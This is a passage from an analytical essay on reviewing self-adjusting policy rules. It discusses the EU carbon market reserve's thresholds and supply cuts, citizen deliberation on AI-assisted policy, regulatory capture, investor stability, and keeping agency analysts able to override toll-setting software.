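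The thresholds would fall by 4 percent a year from 2029, so the limits on the automatic system would themselves update automatically. The Commission also wants to count the permits in circulation differently, which would lower the figure by about 173 million. For 2025, this change would have had a larger effect than the proposed 12 percent rule. With the new definition and the current thresholds, officials would have withheld 17.5 million permits instead of 190.5 million. With the old definition and the 12 percent rule, they would have withheld 123 million.

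The most important choice is how fast the total supply of new permits falls. It now falls each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline. The Commission proposes slowing this to 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036. It argues that the present path would take the total to zero around 2040 and go beyond what EU climate law requires. *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (Dwyer, 2026) reports an estimate by WWF and other analysts that the July proposal would add about 2 billion tonnes of emissions.

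The slower path depends partly on buying credits for emission cuts abroad. By January 2033 the Commission would have to report whether enough good, affordable credits were available. If they were not, the yearly reduction from 2036 would be 2.7 percent, according to ICAP. Setting this fallback in advance avoids a gap later, although the Commission would be judging its own plan.

Legislators set the thresholds and percentages, the total supply and the cancellation limit, and they define what counts as a permit in circulation. They have also been willing to change an expiry date well in advance. In a newer carbon market for heating and road fuels, unreleased permits in the reserve were due to expire at the end of 2030, but a text from the Council of the EU provides for them to remain valid.

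### Citizens and the reopening of goals

Elected politicians, officials and organised interests did most of the work of changing the EU reserve. Other people could also take part when a policy's goals are reopened, and Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) propose one way to involve them, in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*. They object to adding up individual preferences, as researchers do when they ask people to vote on whom a self-driving car should hit. They would instead bring together groups with conflicting interests to discuss the choice, whether or not the groups agree.

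Shen and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about its accuracy, while defendants may care more about how often it wrongly labels someone as a risk. Shen and colleagues suggest that participants could write a policy proposal together, and that researchers could test whether the discussion changed the participants' minds. They had not tried the method when they wrote this short position paper.

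*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "democracy-in-the-loop" framework for citizens' assemblies that use AI, for example to translate or summarise what people say. Under the framework, participants should be able to question the software and influence how it works, and "meaningful frictions" deliberately slow them down so that they examine its assumptions. In a 2024 experiment, the researchers held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, where people used a purpose-built AI platform during guided discussions. The workshops tested AI as an aid to deliberation, but did not test whether citizens could reset the goal of a self-adjusting tax or toll.

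Ohren and colleagues also warn that choosing participants can hide a political decision. An algorithm for the Global Assembly, an international citizens' assembly, excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, although climate change affects those states more than most.

Ireland has come closer to involving citizens in setting a policy parameter, though without any learning software. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 people spent two weekends on climate change, and 80 percent of them said they would be willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. The assembly discussed the principle, but parliament chose the schedule in a 2020 law that raises the carbon tax each year until it reaches €100 a tonne in 2030.

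A review's recommendation can take years to become a rule. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a US study of 16 federal rules that took about four years on average; the slowest took nearly 14. With a review every five years, a change that took four years would take effect only a year before the next review. The Georgetown University group proposes faster rulemaking in repeated rounds, and "policy sandboxes" in which regulators could adjust the settings of an experimental rule under close supervision. The proposals are mainly for regulating digital businesses and would need new legislation. For tolls or benefits, a faster procedure would give people without lobbyists less time to find out about a change.

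### Reviews that industry can influence

People without lobbyists are already at a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues report that US regulators tend to give too much weight to comments from industry and other well-resourced groups. Environmental campaigners at the EEB see similar favour towards industry in the EU's carbon market. Their *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* criticises the lower intake rate, the end of cancellation and the continued free permits.

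It is hard to tell how far this was capture. Respondents to the Commission's consultation considered raising the 400 million limit important more often than any other change to the reserve, but companies that have to buy permits had an unusually strong reason to respond. Legislators then refused to end cancellation, which suggests that industry did not control the outcome. A concession to industry can also be right, for instance if factories would otherwise move abroad and emit just as much there.

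Omitting reviews would not solve the problem, because whoever influenced the original rule would keep their advantage. Legislators could instead require the reviewer to publish the effects on each group before the consultation begins. Listing the gains and losses for steelmakers, households and people living in 2050 would make the last group's losses harder to overlook, even though it would not give them a vote.

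### Stability for people who have to plan

The OECD's concern about unstable policy signals also applies to frequent reviews. Suppose a steel company can spend €100 million on equipment that avoids 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If permits cost €75 a tonne, the company recovers its money in a little over 13 years, but at €60 it takes nearly 17. With a review every five years, the company faces at least two reviews before it breaks even, so it may delay the investment.

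Prices can also respond to political talk before the rules change. Politicians had called for weakening or even suspending the EU carbon market, so some traders expected bigger changes than the Commission proposed in April 2026, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*. CE Delft reports that the carbon price fell by 3.9 percent after the announcement and soon recovered. By July, an analyst quoted by S&P Global thought traders had largely priced in the lower intake rate, which would not apply until 2028.

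These reactions do not show that scheduled reviews caused the uncertainty. The April proposal came before the wider review, and politicians can call for suspension in any month. A review date guarantees a minimum number of reopenings but does not prevent others. Long notice helps because companies can plan for a change two years away. Refusing all reviews would not give them certainty, since legislators could still change the rule at any time, with less warning.

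### Whether anyone can still take over

All these devices depend on someone being able to set the parameter when the decision returns to people. An agency can lose that ability gradually, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. When software sets the tolls, the analysts who used to set them take other jobs, their models go out of date, and the supplier may be the only one who understands the data. The board would then have to rely on the supplier's assessment of its own product at the five-year review.

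A sunset clause could then have the opposite of its intended effect. If the power to update lapsed and nobody at the agency could work out a reasonable toll, the board would have little choice but to renew it. A stopping rule has the same problem, because an operator with nothing to put in the software's place will hesitate to switch it off.

Cohen and colleagues describe a related morale problem, in which regulators come to doubt that they can improve anything. They want agencies to have the resources to analyse problems themselves. For a toll road, this could mean keeping three analysts who calculate an independent toll every quarter, explain any large difference from the software's, and run the road by their own method for one week a year. The contract would have to give the analysts the traffic data in a usable form. At $120,000 each, they would cost $360,000 a year, or about 1 cent per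 trip on a road with 100,000 trips a day. The board would also have to protect the analysts' jobs in years when the software worked well and they seemed to have nothing to do.
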